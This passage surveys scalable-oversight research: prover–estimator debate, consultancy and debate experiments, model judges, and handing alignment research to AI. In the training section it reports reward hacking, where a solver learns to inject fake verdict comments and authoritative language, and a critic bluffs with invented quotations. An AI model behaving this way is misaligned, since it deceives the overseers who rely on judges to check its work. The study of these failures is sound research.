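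Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscated arguments because the first model must write every step in a form that people could judge, and the second can then examine them all. But the argument may be too long to write out. Suppose a model solves a problem in a thousand steps, using shortcuts it learned in training, and each shortcut would take a thousand steps to justify to a person. The full argument would then have a million steps. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a recursive version in which the model writes its own thousand steps, its opponent disputes one, and the model expands only that one. This takes two thousand steps instead of a million, but the opponent again has to know which step to dispute.

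### Prover–estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, no longer require the opponent to locate the error. One model, Alice, is the prover, and the other, Bob, is the estimator. A debate goes roughly as follows:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the claim at issue is true. Alice gets a small reward that depends on how well her answer agrees with Bob's estimate.
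2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and divides the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob says how likely each combination of true and false subclaims is. If this implies a different probability for the claim than he gave before, Alice gains points if she predicted the direction of the change and loses points if she predicted the opposite.
4. Alice chooses one subclaim, and steps 2 and 3 repeat for it with higher stakes.
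5. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim, and the scoring compares Bob's probability with that verdict.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Suppose she presents the four claims from the recipe, and neither she nor Bob knows which one is false. Bob can say that exactly one is false and give each a 75 percent chance of being true. If Alice bets that 75 percent is too low for one of them, she has a three in four chance of gaining 25 points and a one in four chance of losing 75. Her average gain is zero, so an error that neither of them can find no longer helps her.

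Suppose instead that Alice is honest and has a correct argument with fifty steps, all of them necessary. Bob can insist that the conclusion is false because one step is wrong, while claiming not to know which. He is completely wrong about the conclusion, but his probability for each step is off by only 2 percentage points, so Alice gains little by exposing him on any one of them. Her argument needs to be stable, so that small errors about the subclaims can't add up to a large error about the main claim. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the main claim's answer is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε, so a lower ρ is better.

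For the fifty necessary steps, ρ is 50. Suppose instead that a claim is true if most studies of a drug find that it works, and two-thirds do. About a quarter of the favorable studies would have to be wrong to overturn this majority, so ρ is about 4, however many studies there are.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved a completeness result: if Alice can correctly answer every subclaim that comes up and her argument is ρ-stable, she can guarantee an average score of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any Bob, where d is the number of levels of subclaims. They also proved a soundness result: if Alice is dishonest, some Bob with moderately more computing power can keep her average score close to what she would earn for the share of questions she answers correctly. The soundness result doesn't require stability, so the protocol rejects an unstable argument even when its conclusion is true.

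These guarantees hold on average over many questions and do not ensure a correct verdict on each one. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but the procedure for constructing him needs the true answers, so nobody could run it. The bound on Bob's computing power includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. That factor is 4,096 for four subclaims and about 10⁴⁵ for fifty, so Alice has to divide each claim into only a few parts. Irving wrote in an online discussion that Bob has to know roughly what Alice knows, and that the protocol won't work against a much stronger Alice. The main theorem was wrong in an earlier version of the paper because of how it defined stability. Three researchers found and fixed the error and became coauthors on the July 2026 version.

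### Barnes's objection

Barnes called the technical work impressive but wrote that it shouldn't substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She also found the title "a bit misleading". An overseer can always avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, but she and Christiano had asked how to do this without also rejecting honest arguments that look the same. She said the new protocol doesn't solve their original examples, and that stability excludes any proof in which every step has to be right.

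Barnes saw two ways the problem might still be manageable. Obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice, either because they are hard to construct or because most true answers a model can reach also have a short, stable argument. Alternatively, a better protocol might detect when the debaters understand an argument well enough to look for a flaw in the right place.

Irving replied, "I agree with this!" He added that later oversight experiments had been too weak to detect the problem, and that he hoped for more debates with human participants and for data sets designed to provoke obfuscation. Jacob Pfau, another debate researcher, was less ready to agree and suggested that the result should change the minds of people who had thought obfuscation could also make a judge accept false claims. He too considered it a priority to find out how often stable arguments exist.

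*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) says that stable arguments exist whenever enough independent evidence supports the truth, but leaves open how often this happens. A person may also misjudge whether evidence is independent. For example, ten favorable studies may seem independent but share one faulty data set, which makes them closer to one study than to ten. The paper suggests that a protocol could require Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims, where every step matters, and use debate for the rest.

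### How many judgements an overseer needs

Stability also determines how much work an overseer must do to check an argument. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces Bob's probabilities with a simpler choice. Alice divides her claim into subclaims and says which are true. If Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, she loses. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random for the next round, with odds set by the protocol.

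Suppose a claim depends on whether most of 99 papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 are wrong, and Bob has a better than one in four chance of picking a wrong one. If she says that only 50 do, a single mistake would reverse the result, and Bob can object that the argument is too sensitive. With three levels of such subclaims, one debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a false claim, and 293 debates have about a 99 percent chance. Checking everything would mean examining 99³, or nearly a million, subclaims.

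This protocol's guarantee holds for every individual question, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box that gives answers but has no known structure to exploit. For such protocols, the number of judgements needed to find a flaw, including those the debaters predict for themselves, grows as ρ^d. This supports Barnes's view that unstable arguments remain a problem. The kind of protocol she hopes for would have to use something more, such as the debaters' understanding of where errors are likely.

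Stable problems may not require a second model. *How to Avoid Debate* considers computations whose result stays the same even if a small share of the human judgements in them are wrong. If that share is 5 percent, a false result requires errors in more than 5 percent of the judgements, and 59 random checks will find at least one error 95 percent of the time. If a result depends on every judgement, the overseer may have to check them all, and Barbara, Chiesa and Guan had already proved that no interactive proof can avoid this in general.

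The model must not be able to adjust an answer based on the overseer's other questions. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) prevent this by restoring the model to a saved state before each question, so that it can't remember the others. In their test, the checker consulted the judge a median of about 76 times to check computations that used the judge up to 67 million times. But the judge was a small program that recognizes handwritten digits, and the method saved time overall only for computations with more than about seven million judgements. The guarantee also fails if the model can store notes somewhere the overseer doesn't reset.

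Training models to debate this way has so far gone badly. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models as prover and estimator on questions about long texts. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 percent, and the prover's behavior hardly changed. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave nearly all of them a probability close to 50 percent. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and the way models learn, though they also list the small models and limited computing power as likely causes. They don't think the result refutes the theory. They did not test obfuscated arguments, because the models failed to learn even in debates with no attempt to hide an error.

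## Whether an opposing model exposes false explanations

An overseer who knows only school chemistry can't find the mistake in the page defending A, but a second model might. Suppose the second model points out that a molecule in the third step has a carbon atom with five bonds. The overseer remembers that carbon forms four, counts the bonds and rejects A. Now suppose the model instead objects that the base in that step is too weak to remove the proton. This objection may also be true, but the overseer can't tell, and the first model can reply that the base is strong enough.

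Debate relies on objections like the one about the bonds. The central claim of *AI safety via debate* is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Irving, Christiano and Amodei call this an empirical matter, so it may hold for some questions and judges but not for others. In their version, one model's win is the other's loss, but neither has to defend a wrong answer, and both may give the same answer. If models usually lose debates when they lie, training them to win should favor telling the truth.

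"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of someone choosing a vacation. One model suggests Alaska and the other suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The person never sees a full comparison of the two places and only has to judge the last point, on the assumption that a model with a better reply would have used it.

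Using an opposing model to expose false explanations assumes that the opponent is about as capable as the model it opposes, because a much stronger model could give ones that the opponent can't refute. Two copies of the same model are equally capable, but they may overlook the same errors. The opponent must also be rewarded for exposing false explanations, since two models rewarded for cooperating could both defend the same false explanation.

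The judge has to tell good objections to wrong answers from bad objections to right ones. Irving, Christiano and Amodei worried about belief bias, the tendency of people to rate an argument by whether its conclusion matches what they already believe. They also worried that some arguments would depend on concepts the judge doesn't understand.

"AI Safety via Debate" reports a test of this idea with a small neural network as the judge. Two players saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing pixels to the judge, six in total. The honest player argued for the right digit, and the liar argued for a wrong digit that it had to name in advance. From six random pixels, the judge identified 59.4 percent of the digits, but the honest player won 88.9 percent of the debates. When the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance, the honest player won only 74.4 percent.

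The liar succeeded mostly by claiming that the digit was an 8 or a 9. The players could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, so the honest player couldn't refute the lie simply by showing the judge an empty spot where an 8 would have a line.

### Consultancy and the first experiments

Researchers measure what an opponent adds by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can ask it questions. The researchers usually assign the answer, and it is wrong half the time, so the assignment gives no hint of which answer is right. The judge has to rely on the model's case and on what they already know.

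Zhang and colleagues note that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a judge in consultancy. But an ordinary assistant chooses its own answer, and its choice is evidence that the answer is correct. Debate could therefore beat consultancy with assigned answers and still be no better than an ordinary assistant. For this reason, some researchers use "open consultancy", in which the model argues for the answer it chose.

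Most early experiments used QuALITY, a set of questions about long texts such as science-fiction stories. Parrish and colleagues published two studies in 2022 in which people wrote short arguments. Three larger studies followed: *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael and colleagues, 2023), *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024) and *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton and colleagues, 2024).

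| Study | Who argued | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues (2022) | People, for one or two turns | No significant gain in judges' accuracy |
| Michael and colleagues (2023) | People or GPT-4, with the text hidden from the judge | Debate helped when people argued, but not when GPT-4 did |
| Khan and colleagues (2024) | Language models, with the text hidden from the judge | Judges were wrong in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates |
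| Kenton and colleagues (2024) | Language models, on a wider range of tasks | Little benefit over the judge answering alone when no text was hidden |

When a judge chooses between two answers and the consultant is right half the time, discrimination is twice the judge's accuracy, minus 100 percentage points. Khan and colleagues' error rates therefore give a discrimination of 56 points for consultancy and 76 for debate.

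Their judges could not read the text, but the debaters could quote it, and one genuine quotation can settle what happens in a story. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that debate's advantage weakens when the judge can read the passage too. They infer that some of the gain came from finding evidence rather than from checking arguments better. The overseer in the exam example already has the whole page but doesn't know enough chemistry to judge it, so the last row of the table is the most relevant to that case.

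### People as judges

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half of whom accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and half of whom were skeptical of it. Participants judged claims such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones. They gave a verdict before and after three rounds of debate or consultancy with GPT-4o, which had reference sources to cite. Over 448 sessions of each kind, accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent with debate and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent with consultancy.

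Rahman and colleagues also report that people ended up accepting the consultant's answer in about 84 percent of sessions when it was right and 63 percent when it was wrong. That gap of about 21 points is slightly smaller than the 23-point gap that the same people's first verdicts imply. After debate, the gap was 40 points.

The consultant persuaded people to switch from the wrong answer to the right one 75 percent of the time it tried, and from the right answer to the wrong one 51 percent of the time.

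Debate also made people's confidence more accurate than consultancy did. The Brier score is the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. People scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. The consultancy score is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always reporting 50 percent confidence.

Debate beat consultancy by 15.2 points among people who accepted the consensus. Among skeptics the lead was 4.7 points, which could be chance. The consultant, GPT-4o, also had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. It would presumably have been right more often if it had chosen its own answers, and people might have done better with a single adviser than this comparison suggests.

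Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people across five conditions. The questions were about technologies that most people know little about, such as 3D-printed organs and quantum computers. Each person chose between two statements, read an exchange written by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent with debate but went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent with consultancy.

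The improvement with debate is probably smaller than it looks. The debate group started below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so its members would have improved to about 50 percent by ignoring the debate and guessing again. The published percentages imply that the debate group had 92 people and the consultancy group had 80, which gives debate's final 9-point lead a margin of error of about 15 points.

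Two other groups in the same study also read a debate and answered again before discussing the question with others. Across all three groups, accuracy rose from about 48 to 59 percent among 324 people, which is unlikely to be luck. Debate probably helped people without specialist knowledge, but they were still wrong about four times in ten.

Accuracy rose further, from 43.1 to 62.5 percent, when Carro and colleagues took a majority vote among people who had read the debate. Weighting votes by confidence raised it to 65.3 percent. Discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy. Confidence was a useful signal, since people who reported at least 75 out of 100 were right 74 percent of the time.

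Both studies used free-form debate, in which models write ordinary prose and don't have to divide their claims into parts. The guarantees for prover–estimator debate therefore don't apply. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) examine the limits of this format in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*.

### Models as judges

To use debate on a large scale, developers would need models as judges, because people can't read millions of exchanges. Carro and colleagues found that debate helped model judges much less consistently than it helped people. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8 to 90.4 percent after debate. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, though this drop could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent, which is no better than guessing.

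Carro and colleagues suggest that the stronger judges already knew most of the facts, so debate could add little. They also prompted Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a true or false general belief about each topic. Debate raised its accuracy from 91.4 to 93.4 percent when the belief was true, but lowered it from 13.1 to 8.1 percent when the belief was false. This resembles belief bias, though the model may just have been following the prompt.

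Elasky and colleagues studied when a judge model benefits from hearing an opponent. A proposer solved a programming problem or a puzzle from ARC-AGI-2, which asks for the rule behind a set of colored grids. A critic then agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker judge decided whether it was right. The judge could see the whole problem, so hidden text could not explain a benefit. They compared the results with open consultancy, in which a single model argues for the answer it chose, so assigned wrong answers could not explain a benefit either.

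The critic helped in three of five model combinations. In those three, judges accepted wrong solutions 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often than in consultancy and rejected right solutions about as often, so discrimination rose by roughly the same amount. In the other two, the critic made no clear difference.

Unlike the others, the successful combinations had both a critic that was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and a judge that checked the critic's objections instead of just summarizing them. Some objections were easy to check. For example, a critic might give an input for which a program produces the wrong output, and the judge could work through that one case.

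In the unsuccessful combinations, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when there was a critic. In a sample of correct verdicts reviewed by Elasky and colleagues, one such judge, GPT-OSS-20B, had worked through the solution itself in 67 to 82 percent of consultancies but only 16 to 31 percent of debates.

Where the critic helped, the judge classified solutions about as well as the critic did. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message rather than from later rebuttals. On the programming problems, a second consultant didn't help as much as the critic, so the benefit did not come simply from using more computing power. Because they tested only five combinations, Elasky and colleagues regard their explanation as a well-supported hypothesis.

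Weak judges may also have trouble following a dispute. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models instead worked through their disagreement step by step and tried to reach a consensus for the judge to verify. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the two models, the weakest judge did 6.3 percent better than with debate, while two stronger judges did 3.7 and 2.8 percent worse. A consensus may be easier to follow, but the judge gets no warning if both models make the same mistake.

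### Training with debate

Debate was originally a proposal for training models as well as checking their answers. A model trained to win a judge's approval may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. If an opponent is rewarded for exposing errors, wrong answers should win approval less often.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this at Google DeepMind on competition-style math problems. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, is training in which a model's verdicts provide the reward. The experiment compared two versions:

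1. In the baseline, a solver wrote a solution and a weaker judge voted on it eight times. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favor.
2. In debate, a critic first wrote a short case against the solution. The solver again received the share of votes in its favor, and the critic received the rest.

One model, comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash, trained in both roles. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, did not change during training. Kenton and colleagues used the answer key only to measure results.

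In the baseline, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell from a peak of 72.6 percent. The solver had learned to use authoritative language and insert comments made to look like someone else's verdict. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed close to it. Training directly on the answer key reached 77.3 percent.

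The stability matters more than the two extra points. Without an answer key, developers can't see when accuracy peaks, so they may keep training long after the solver has started to exploit the judge.

Training also had some bad effects on the critic. Early on, it often confirmed that a solution was right, but later it rarely did, even when its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions. Some of its objections identified steps that the solver had skipped. Others were nitpicks, such as questions about whether a problem involved real or complex numbers. The nitpicks sometimes won a few of the judge's votes but rarely a majority.

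In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues prevented this with limits of 50 to 150 words, which also left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. They think that without a restriction like this, debate training will by default produce models that exploit the judge.

They also weakened the judge by not letting it reason before its verdict. The critic then bluffed, often by inventing quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply made the verdicts more reliable and the solver more accurate, although its replies became more aggressive. This somewhat supports longer debates when the judge is weak, even though rebuttals added nothing in Elasky and colleagues' experiment, which involved no training.

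Other researchers have encountered the same problem. Kenton and colleagues report that in a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Voudouris, Witte and Akata, which shows that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win. A more varied jury might reduce this risk, because its members would be less likely to share a weakness.

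Carro and colleagues' panels of model judges give this idea some support. In panels of seven copies of one model, outnumbered judges who were right changed their answers 16.5 percent of the time, compared with 8.6 percent for those who were wrong. In panels of seven different models, the rates were 11.1 percent for those who were right and 27.8 percent for those who were wrong, so discussion favored correct answers. But the judges in the varied panels also had different personas, and the experiment doesn't show which difference mattered.

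### What an unrefuted explanation is worth

Suppose the opponent has attacked the page defending C and the judge still finds it convincing. How much this should raise the overseer's confidence depends on three probabilities. Let f be the chance that the opponent finds and states the error in a wrong explanation, and r the chance that the judge then recognizes it. Let s be the chance that a bad objection makes the judge reject a right explanation. If the judge accepts everything else, the likelihood ratio for an explanation that survives is

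(1 − s) / (1 − f × r)

If f and r are both 90 percent and s is 5 percent, the ratio is 0.95/0.19, or 5. An overseer who started at even odds on C should then be about 83 percent sure of it. If the judge recognizes only half the errors the opponent points out, the ratio falls to 1.7 and the overseer should be only 63 percent sure.

Discrimination in this model is f × r − s, where f × r is how often good objections succeed against wrong explanations and s is how often bad objections succeed against right ones. An opponent helps only if f × r is greater than s. An opponent that learns to nitpick can raise s without finding any more errors. When an argument is obfuscated, the opponent rarely finds the flaw, so f is close to zero and the overseer learns almost nothing from the argument's survival.

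A further test by Kenton and colleagues shows why f and r need separate attention. They trained the critic on fixed solutions, this time using the answer key. The critic learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong when that was its only task, but it improved only slowly when it had to bring the weaker judge to the right verdict. Recognizing a wrong solution was evidently much easier than convincing the judge that it was wrong.

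In most debate experiments, researchers either assigned the wrong answers or used a model's ordinary mistakes. A model that can choose what to defend may find an error that the opponent tends to miss or the judge tends to excuse, as the liar did by claiming that a digit was an 8. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, therefore propose measuring a debate design by the accuracy of the most persuasive answer, which can be low even when the design does well on average.

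Debate can make judges considerably better at telling true explanations from false ones, but winning a debate doesn't prove an explanation correct. For surviving a debate to be as strong evidence as passing Freivalds' check ten times, f × r would have to exceed 99.9 percent for every error the explanation's author might choose. No experiment on debate has come close to that figure.

An objection can prove that an explanation is wrong. A carbon atom with five bonds shows that the derivation of A is faulty, and an input that makes a program fail shows that the program is wrong, no matter who points it out. But if the opponent finds nothing wrong with the page for C, the page may have no errors, or the opponent may have missed one.

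## Questions with no agreed way to check the answer

An overseer can reject the page defending A because it includes a carbon atom with five bonds, and everyone who knows chemistry agrees that carbon forms four. On many questions, the two sides have no such agreed fact to appeal to.

In ethics, people often disagree about the premises. Suppose a model argues that eating meat is wrong because it causes suffering for a small pleasure, and causing suffering for a small pleasure is always wrong. A program could check that the conclusion follows. But someone who thinks animal suffering counts for little will reject the second premise, and the proof gives them no reason to accept it.

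In some areas of philosophy, people disagree about which steps are valid. *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* compares philosophy to extending a concept from familiar cases to unfamiliar ones, such as from pain in animals to pain in a computer program. Philosophers can disagree about what consistency requires in such cases. One may say that we must treat a program that reports pain like an animal that cries out, while another may think the resemblance is superficial.

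Long-range forecasts do have an agreed test, but the result comes too late for an overseer who has to act on the forecast this year. A forecast of the world's population in 2100, for example, won't be proved right or wrong until then.

There may be no agreed way to check a proposal for making AI safe. For example, a model might generate an argument that a training method will keep a far more capable future system honest. People may disagree about what honesty means for such a system and whether results from present systems carry over to it. By the time they find out whether the method works, it may be too late to correct a mistake.

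In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people judge it. They judge some by a clear numerical measure, such as how well a model predicts text, and ordinary science by experiments and mathematics. In what he calls conceptual research, which includes philosophy and futurism, people think, argue and reach a view, but never get to see the answer. He thinks people have judged science fairly well and conceptual research poorly, citing how long disagreements in philosophy and politics last. He doesn't conclude that models must be bad at conceptual research, and he already finds them better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates.

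Carlsmith also quotes Yudkowsky's complaint that people had spent ten years arguing about whether to believe him or Paul Christiano on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Yudkowsky considered both of them honest. If readers couldn't settle a dispute between two honest people, he saw little hope that they could check the claims of an AI system that might be lying.

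### Whether judging research is easier than producing it

AI companies hope that models will do much of the research on alignment. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), by Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, rests this hope on the belief that "evaluating alignment research is substantially easier than producing it." The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In most fields, judging a piece of work is easier than producing it.
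2. Alignment research is one of these fields.
3. AI assistants can make the judging easier still.
4. People who can judge the work can train models to produce it, by rewarding good work.
5. People can therefore leave most of the research to models and spend their own time reviewing it.

Checking an answer is usually easier than producing one, but there are exceptions. One discussed at Leike's talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* was handwritten signatures, since signing your name is easier than telling whether a given scribble is your signature. Leike claimed that checking is easier in academic research, including alignment research.

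John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, denies that alignment research is easy to judge. If a model searches for proposals that reviewers like, it will also find proposals that fool them, as in Yudkowsky's argument from selection. Wentworth thinks judging is easy in mathematics and physics because mathematicians and physicists have precise definitions of what they study, which alignment researchers still lack. Christiano replied that people can also recognize a good definition more easily than they can invent one. He placed alignment somewhere between mathematics and fields where everything depends on complicated judgments, and expected some kinds of alignment research to be much easier to judge than others.

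Christiano also thought it clear that recognizing a good encryption system, or an attack on one, is easier than coming up with it. Wei Dai, who has long written about AI and philosophy, replied with the example of AES, a widely used encryption standard. He guessed that designing AES took about a tenth of the effort spent learning which attacks a good cipher must resist. Both could be right. Checking a cipher is fairly easy once a field knows what to look for, but learning that may take decades, and alignment research is young. Dai thought philosophy was a closer comparison than cryptography.

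Leike also argued that if people can't judge alignment proposals, everyone is in trouble, because a person who found a good proposal couldn't convince others to use it. But a person's proposal usually contains honest mistakes, while training on reviewers' approval can favor mistakes that reviewers overlook. In one commenter's invented example of the danger, 2²⁰⁰ possible proposals would convince a reviewer and only 2¹⁰⁰ of those would work, so a convincing proposal picked at random has about one chance in 10³⁰ of working.

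Christiano objected that the same count would condemn proposals by people, however clever. Nobody picks proposals at random, so the count doesn't measure how often a convincing proposal works. That depends on how the author arrived at the proposal. Wentworth replied that people can observe their own reasoning and explain it to others, whereas a model could more easily fake a line of reasoning that people find natural. Carlsmith similarly notes that researchers often have good evidence that a colleague is trying to get things right, and that this may be harder to get for an AI system.

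Judging an answer can be too hard even if it is easier than producing one. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* grants that OpenAI may be right that judging is easier, but says that alignment research is currently difficult to evaluate.

Wentworth's *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) compares people who would have an AI do alignment research to the client in a comedy sketch. The client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some of them in green ink. When the expert says this is impossible, the client doesn't understand, and might well prefer a worse expert who agrees. Wentworth expects the client's ignorance to be the main obstacle, and a cleverer or more honest expert does little to fix it.

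In one example, someone asks a model whether they will be happy with the results of its plan. A colleague's tools show that the model isn't trying to deceive anyone, so their boss trusts the answer. But the model has only predicted what text would follow such a question on the internet. Companies now train their assistants to do much more than predict internet text, so this particular mistake is dated, but an answer can still be wrong without any deception.

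A commenter replied that Wentworth's argument proves too much, since people pay others to think for them all the time. A later review of the essay argues that understanding an idea is easier than inventing it, so a client can get some value from an expert by moving one step at a time and reflecting on each proposal. It adds that this requires strong protection against deception, which nobody yet knows how to build.

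Leike has since found encouragement in gradual progress. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes him as saying, "We can evolve our mitigations and safeguards incrementally with our models." This incremental approach works for failures that people notice, but Wentworth's client can't tell that anything has gone wrong and so doesn't know to correct it.

### Finding flaws and rejecting bad proposals

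OpenAI trained a model to criticize summaries, and people who read the criticisms found 50 percent more flaws on average. The criticisms also helped with summaries that people had deliberately made plausible but wrong. This is some evidence that reviewers with assistance can find many flaws, but handing research over to models requires the stronger claim that reviewers will accept almost no bad proposals.

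Assistance can help reviewers find more flaws and still leave most of the proposals they accept unsound. Suppose a model writes 1,000 alignment proposals, of which 50 are sound and 950 have a fatal flaw. Reviewers find the flaw in 40 percent of the bad proposals without assistance and in 60 percent with it. With assistance, they still accept 380 bad proposals, so even if they accept all 50 sound ones, only about 12 percent of the accepted proposals are sound. For 90 percent to be sound, the reviewers could accept only about five of the 950 bad ones, or roughly half a percent.

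Leike made a similar distinction. He thought it unlikely that people could reject every bad proposal, but was less sure of this for the first models that could do useful alignment research. He also pointed out that rejecting good proposals matters less than accepting bad ones, because a model can always write more. But some of the additional proposals will also be bad. If reviewers accept only five of the 50 sound proposals and want nine in ten of those they accept to be sound, they can accept at most about one in every 1,700 bad proposals.

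OpenAI warned that AI assistance could amplify subtle biases in the assistant. If the model that writes a proposal and the model that criticizes it miss the same flaw, the reviewer may become more confident in a bad proposal.

### Persuasion in philosophy and ethics

Michael Dickens, who writes about AI risk, argues that even a well-meaning AI system could do lasting damage by persuading people of a mistaken philosophy. Suppose a developer trains a model in moral philosophy by having professional philosophers rate its arguments. The training rewards arguments that the philosophers find persuasive, whether or not they are correct. With no agreed way to check the answer, both the philosophers and the model might miss a mistake, and people could build permanent institutions on it.

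Dickens considers penalizing a model when raters approve of a provably wrong argument, but he doubts that this would work. One difficulty is that few claims in ethics are provably wrong, so the penalties would mostly apply to other subjects. The model might learn to be more careful about arithmetic without becoming any less persuasive about morality.

Dai had earlier described two ways that relying on AI for philosophy could fail. Models might not become good enough at philosophy in time, or they might lead people to conclusions they would not have reached by themselves. He thinks people are prone to accepting bad philosophical ideas but somehow make progress together over long periods, and that AI could disrupt whatever makes this progress possible.

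Leike agreed that philosophy is harder to judge than technical work, and said he could easily imagine an AI writing a charismatic manifesto that would be very hard to refute. But he doubted that avoiding the worst risks requires solving many new philosophical problems, and thought some questions, such as which beings deserve moral concern, could wait. Dai answered that needing to solve even a few could be a serious problem. He also expected AI systems, or people on their behalf, to argue soon that AIs deserve rights, and he didn't think society could put off a reply.

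In another exchange, someone hoped that AI assistants could recognize philosophy written to persuade, or at least give equally persuasive counterarguments. Dai asked how anyone would train a model to distinguish such writing from correct philosophy that happens to be persuasive. Counterarguments help a reader who can judge which side is better, as in debate, but two equally persuasive essays may leave the reader no closer to knowing which is right.

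Bentham's Bulldog (2026) takes nearly the opposite view from Dickens. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* argues that people should give most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that change their values in response to moral arguments, once those systems are aligned, coherent and well tested. The blogger thinks this would be better than locking in the values people hold now, since those may be mistaken too. But testing whether such a system changes its values for good reasons requires the ability to tell good moral arguments from merely persuasive ones, which Dickens and Dai say is missing.

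*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) found that a model's advice on everyday moral dilemmas was no more persuasive with good reasons than with none, and may have been less persuasive with bad ones. Readers therefore seem to have been somewhat able to notice bad reasons, but most of the persuasion came from the advice itself. The result may not extend to long philosophical arguments, in which bad reasons are harder to spot.

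### Estimates that new facts can overturn

Some arguments justify an estimate without proving it. Philosophers call these arguments defeasible, meaning that a new fact can overturn them. By contrast, the conclusion of a valid proof still follows whatever premises are added.

In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, studied a common kind of defeasible argument. It assumes that two quantities are unrelated until someone gives a reason to think otherwise. In symbols, if E means the average value, the default estimate for two quantities X and Y is

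E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y]

Mathematicians often make this assumption about primes, although a number is either prime or not and chance has nothing to do with it. Suppose an overseer wants to know how many whole numbers n up to a million have the property that n, n + 2 and n + 4 are all prime. A model could argue as follows:

1. There are 78,498 primes up to a million, so about 7.85 percent of these numbers are prime. If the three conditions are unrelated, the count should be about 1,000,000 × 0.0785³, or 484.
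2. The conditions are in fact related, because n, n + 2 and n + 4 are either all odd or all even. Every prime except 2 is odd, and about 15.7 percent of odd numbers up to a million are prime. The revised estimate is 500,000 × 0.157³, or about 1,935.

Only one triple of primes has the form n, n + 2, n + 4. One of these three numbers is always divisible by 3, because they leave different remainders when divided by 3. The only prime divisible by 3 is 3 itself, so the triple must contain 3, and the only triple of primes in this pattern that does is 3, 5 and 7.

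The model's statements about odd and even numbers were all true, and a careful overseer could have checked them, but they moved the estimate further from the right answer. An author who wanted a large count could stop there. The same two steps also give 1,935 for the pattern n, n + 2 and n + 6, which has no such obstacle and a count of about 1,400. An overseer who saw only those steps couldn't tell for which pattern the estimate was nearly right.

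Christiano, Neyman and Xu wanted a general procedure, which they call a heuristic estimator, for this kind of reasoning. It would estimate a precisely defined quantity from a set of arguments about it, and revise the estimate as it received more. They listed properties it should have, but knew of no candidate with all of them. They left open whether any procedure could accept sensible uses of the presumption of independence without also accepting spurious arguments.

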